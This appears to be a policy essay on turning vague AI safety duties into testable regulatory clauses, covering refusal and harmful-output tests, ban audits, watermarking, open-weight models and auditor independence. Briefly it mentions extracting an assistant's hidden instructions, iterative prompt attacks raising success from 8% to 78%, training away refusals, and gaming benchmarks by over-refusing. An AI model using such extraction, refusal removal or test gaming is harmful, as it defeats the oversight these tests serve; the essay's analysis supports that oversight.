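A requirement more specific than "adequate" safeguards lets the provider and the regulator settle much of their disagreement about what is required before launch. Regulators can choose from five main kinds of requirement, but a provider can meet any of them without making anyone safer.

### Five kinds of requirement

| Requirement | Example | What it would prove | How to comply without reducing harm | Main cost to a small company |
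|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Harmful answers to at most 2% of test prompts | How the service handled those prompts that day | Train on the questions, or refuse anything similar | Grading thousands of answers |
| Procedure | A risk assessment before each launch | That someone did the assessment | Fill in the forms and change nothing | Staff time and consultants |
| Capability | A way to suspend accounts | That the function exists | Build it and hardly ever use it | Building or buying it |
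| Published figure | Bans and appeals every six months | What the provider chose to count | Pick a flattering definition | Record-keeping |
| Outside test | An independent team attacks the service | What the team found in the time it had | Hire a lenient team or limit its access | The team's fee |

If a requirement limits only the percentage of harmful answers, a company can meet it by making its chatbot refuse more questions. *AILuminate* scores a chatbot by the percentage of its answers that are unsafe, so one that refused every prompt would get the top grade, "Excellent", which requires 0.1% or less. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, forbids companies from tuning a system to refuse questions on the tested subjects, and can permanently ban those that do. A regulator would do better to measure refusals directly than to rely on a similar rule.

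Procedural requirements are the easiest to satisfy on paper. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, consists mostly of procedures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of the businesses it surveyed said the standard influenced their practices. MLCommons (2026), while announcing its own testing service, correctly pointed out that the standard doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable. Singh (2026), in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, imagines an AI assistant that has all its certificates and passes a security review, but weeks later an employee gets it to reveal its hidden instructions in a casual chat. Procedures are still the best option for decisions too rare to test, such as whether to report a user to the police.

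Requiring a capability suits functions that either work or don't. A tester can find out in minutes whether a chatbot has an appeal button, but not whether anyone reads the appeals.

Published figures need shared definitions, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's enforcement figures lack. The Center for American Progress wants AI developers to report, in a standard format, how common each category of violation is and how often they act against deployers and users. Deployers would contribute their own data.

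The tester's access limits what an outside test can check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users in December 2025. Companies that gave evaluators more access could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Testing costs a small company as much as a large one, because the precision of a test depends on the number of questions, not the number of users. A start-up with 1,000 customers needs as many questions as a service with a billion. Reading 9,000 answers at a minute each takes 150 hours. In the Stanford survey, 48% of businesses named budget as an obstacle to responsible AI, and 59% named gaps in knowledge. A regulator could help with both by maintaining a shared bank of questions and paying for small companies' first test.

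### "Filter toxic output"

This duty doesn't specify what is toxic, how much of it may get through, or how many harmless requests the filter may block. Once the regulator has defined the harm categories, a checkable version could read:

> For each language in which a provider offers its service, an approved tester must send the complete service 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 harmless prompts on similar subjects and 3,000 everyday prompts. The tester must draw them at random from banks that the provider has not seen. The service passes if the tester can be 95% confident that each true error rate is below its limit.

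| Prompts | Error | Limit on the true rate | Most errors allowed in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The user receives a harmful answer | 2% | 47 |
| Harmless, similar subject | The service refuses | 5% | 130 |
| Everyday | The service refuses | 0.5% | 8 |

The limits are only illustrations, and a regulator should test several existing services before choosing its own. For a limit *L* and *n* prompts, the number of errors allowed is the largest *k* for which:

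Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *L*^*i* × (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05, for *i* from 0 to *k*

The clause allows only 47 harmful answers out of 3,000, rather than the 60 that would equal 2%, because a service with a true rate of 2% would do that well by luck less than 5% of the time. The uncertainty therefore counts against the provider, whereas a service exactly at the pass mark in China's test would pass more than half the time. The stricter limit also means that some acceptable services will fail. One with a true rate of 1.5% would fail the harmful-prompt test about a third of the time. It should be able to try again, but with new questions and with every attempt published.

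The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this matters by distinguishing a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. A regulator wants to know the second, which is less certain. If a tester made 3,000 prompts by rewording 300 originals ten times each, and the service treated all ten versions alike, the test would effectively have only 300 questions. The service could then fail on at most one original and still show a rate below 2%.

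Software can do most of the grading, but people have to check it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends comparing automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample. This comparison is essential when the limit is as low as 2%. AILuminate's grading software deliberately errs towards calling answers unsafe, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. For this clause, people should read every answer that the software marks as harmful and a random sample of the rest.

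An account that sends 3,000 harmful prompts would probably be banned long before it finished. The tester therefore needs many accounts, and the provider has to leave them open but otherwise treat them like any other account. The prompts also stop being secret once they are in the provider's logs, so the tester should use each one only once or have a contract that forbids the provider from keeping them.

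Requiring a test in every language will be expensive. A service that supports 12 languages would need 108,000 prompts, and the provider might drop the less-used languages rather than test them. But without separate tests, speakers of those languages would have to rely on results in English, the language in which AI works best, according to Stanford HAI. Writing good prompts also takes local knowledge. For AILuminate, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on each of two subjects. A regulator could allow smaller samples for less-used languages if the service told users that the results were less certain.

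The clause doesn't measure how well a service resists a determined attacker. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of changes. A regulator could also require the provider to undergo a fixed number of hours of red-teaming and fix what the team finds, without setting a pass mark.

Regulators can't yet take such a test from an official standard. The International Network's guidance leaves out refusal tests and other tests of safeguards. NIST has a testing programme that uses hidden data, but according to its *FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video, and NIST doesn't endorse the products it tests. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global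 AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The standard will cover safety and red-teaming, but ISO lists it as still under development.

### "Block abusive users"

A duty to block abusive users can be met by banning anyone who looks suspicious. A better clause would also protect people from mistakes:

The provider must publish a list of the conduct that leads to a suspension or ban. It must notify a suspended or banned user within 24 hours, naming the rule and the dates of the conduct, unless this would endanger someone or the police have asked for a delay. A person who took no part in the decision must decide any appeal within seven days. If the provider misses this deadline, it must restore the account unless it records a specific risk of serious harm. Every six months, an independent auditor must review a random sample of 1,000 bans on individuals and a separate sample of bans on automated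 accounts. The auditor must also have testers break the rules, record when the provider acts, and then try to return after a ban. The provider must publish the results.

A small company with 80 bans could have all of them reviewed. The fifth item matters because a provider could score perfectly on the fourth by banning only the most obvious offenders.

The clause sets no minimum for catching blocked users who return, because a high minimum would push providers to demand a passport from everyone, and the loss of privacy could easily outweigh the benefit.

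Providers will object to the appeal deadline. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 64 full-time staff to review. A scammer with 5,000 fake accounts could also file 5,000 appeals, hoping the provider would miss the deadline. The regulator could let providers decide appeals from linked accounts together, as long as the auditor checked some of the links. The staffing cost is harder to avoid, but a company that bans millions of accounts should expect to pay people to check for mistakes.

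### "Prevent disinformation"

Nobody can test this duty as a whole, but three parts of it are specific enough:

> (1) The provider must mark the images, sound and video it generates. A public detector must find at least 95% of marked files after each edit in a published list, and may flag at most 0.1% of unmarked files. (2) The service must meet both error limits for requests to impersonate real people or public bodies. (3) The provider must investigate signs of covert networks and keep the evidence. An auditor must examine a random sample of investigations, including those that ended without a ban.

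The list of edits could include screenshots, cropping and heavy compression. The first item excludes text because the short posts typical of influence operations have too few words for a reliable watermark.

For impersonation, the harmless prompts need particular care because a clerk at a real election office might ask for the same letter as a forger. The regulator could decide that the chatbot should write the letter but leave the name of the office blank. The tester could then grade every answer the same way.

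Detection of covert networks is the hardest part to measure, because nobody knows how many networks a provider missed. Testers could run 20 small networks of their own, without publishing the posts, and count how many the provider found within 60 days. The count would probably understate the provider's ability, since real investigations often start with posts on social media or a tip from another company. It would be useful for comparing one year with the next, but it would be unfair to use it as a pass mark.

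A general requirement to be truthful would need an answer key for every subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and experts agree on the answers to 900. A chatbot that gets all 900 right needs another 50 to reach a pass mark of 95%, and it can get them only by agreeing with whoever wrote the key for the disputed questions. The regulator would in effect be requiring chatbots to express particular opinions, so a truth test makes sense only for facts with an official source.

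The category of misinformation also depends on who is in power, while a forged letter from an election office is a forgery under any government. For example, NIST (2026) lists a plan to remove references to misinformation from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

### Models and products out of reach

All three clauses assume that a company runs the service and can change it, so they barely apply to people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

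One proposal is to test a model before its developer releases the files. The tester would run it without a filter, then spend a fixed budget, such as $10,000, trying to train away its refusals. If the resulting model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to keep the files private. Critics object that this favours big companies that sell access to closed models, and that another country may release a similar model anyway. People also have good reasons to run a model at home, including privacy. These objections are strong for ordinary harms such as insults or spam, but much weaker for weapons that could kill thousands of people, because no one can recall the files after release. A university's small model could be exempt if it had no dangerous abilities to begin with.

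A safety test result for one version of a model also shouldn't count for the next. In AILuminate's pilot tests with pictures, commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time and open systems up to 14%, but some open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A new version that understands the request could be more dangerous.

Regulators can also put the duty on whoever offers an open model to the public, such as a website, an app or a cloud host. This would cover the "nudify" sites that Australia acted against. It would do little about a site hosted in a country that ignores the rule, and very small hosts might close if they couldn't pay for the test.

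Deployers are easier to reach because they have a contract with the provider. The Center for American Progress wants safeguards on by default for every deployer and a way for users to report a bad answer to both the deployer and the developer. In 2024, Microsoft asked customers applying for weaker monitoring about their size and industry, on a form that listed seven narrow uses that might qualify. A regulator could require a similar form everywhere.

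The objection is that some deployers need weaker filters. A company that trains content moderators has to show them hateful posts, and a poison control centre has to discuss lethal doses. Providers would also gain power over their customers, some of whom compete with them. The law could address this by listing acceptable reasons, giving the provider ten working days to reply and letting the deployer appeal to the regulator. A deployer that switched off a safeguard would then have to pass the test itself.

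Deployers that keep the defaults could mostly rely on the provider's test result, which would make the rule affordable for small businesses. But under AILuminate, a tested system counts as untested once someone adds a new system prompt, and nearly every deployer adds one. A reasonable compromise is a short check with 300 harmful prompts. If none produced a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers to such prompts would be below 1% with 95% confidence.

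### Who audits, and for how long

Brundage and colleagues looked at how auditing had failed in other industries. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a company certify too much of its own work. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors missed or ignored fraud, and the researchers blame auditors' dependence on a few large clients. The market for AI audits has the same problem, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The White House accord, under which companies hire their own auditors, does not solve it.

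Companies could pay an annual fee to the regulator, which would choose and pay the auditor. Auditors would then have no reason to please the company, except perhaps the hope of a job there. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But there are few qualified auditors, and a regulator in a hurry might accredit weak ones.

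Auditors should also state clearly how much they checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. A certificate issued today should therefore not imply that the auditors could have caught a company hiding its worst results.

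Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days. If a certificate were valid for a year regardless of changes, a provider could loosen its filter the week after an audit and remain certified. The certificate should therefore lapse when the provider changes the model, filter, policy or threshold, unless a short retest shows no decline. The full test could then be repeated once a year. Before the results are published, the provider should be able to correct factual errors, but not negotiate the conclusions.

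### Fixed numbers or flexible duties

Flexible duties cover new harms better, while fixed numbers give companies more certainty. Supporters of flexible duties also argue that numbers go out of date and that companies will stop improving once they reach them. Supporters of fixed numbers reply that a rich company can argue in court for years over what "adequate" means.

A law can combine a general duty that covers new harms with a schedule of numerical limits that the regulator updates every year. AILuminate keeps its limits current by comparing each system with a reference, which is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A system is rated "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. If the reference rate falls from 2% to 1%, a system with a rate of 2% drops from "Good"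 to "Fair". A regulator would still need to set a fixed maximum rate, because otherwise the standard would weaken if the reference systems got worse.

### Public or secret tests

Companies can train their models on public test questions, but a company that fails a secret test can't see whether the grading was fair. A government could also slip political questions into a secret test.

AILuminate splits one pool of prompts into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. The official set is confidential. The grading models are too, because a company could otherwise use them to filter its system's answers and get a perfect score. Reserve prompts help show whether a system has learned the official ones.

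A panel that includes civil liberties groups should read the whole bank of test questions before use, and the regulator should publish the questions and the grades once it retires them. The definitions, limits and grading rules should be public from the start. The Center for American Progress writes that the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. Withholding a framework in this way doesn't protect any test questions, and it prevents the public from judging whether a company has complied.

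### Safety or over-refusal

The limit on wrong refusals should depend on the subject. A regulator could accept many wrong refusals on nerve agents, where few people have an innocent need for details, but very few on first aid or suicide prevention. A refusal can be dangerous, for example when a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed bleach. Some safety advocates still oppose any limit, because a wrong refusal is usually only annoying while a harmful answer can get someone killed.

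Companies may object that a limit on refusals forces them to produce material they find offensive. The limit could apply only to services that present themselves as general-purpose. A Bible study app could then declare that it doesn't discuss sex, and the tester would leave out questions on that subject.

### Monitoring or privacy

In the test of harmful output, the tester writes all the prompts, so nobody has to read users' conversations. That is a good reason to prefer the test to an audit of live traffic.

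Auditing bans is different because the auditor has to read what the banned person wrote. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could also remove names and give the auditor only the flagged messages and a few pages of context. The audit would still intrude on users' privacy, but without it, a wrongly banned user would have to trust the company's own count of its mistakes.

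Privacy groups may also fear that the clause would force services without logs to start keeping them, so the law should state that it does not require logging. A service that only blocks answers and sets short rate limits would have no bans to audit, and it could show the quality of its filter through the hidden test.
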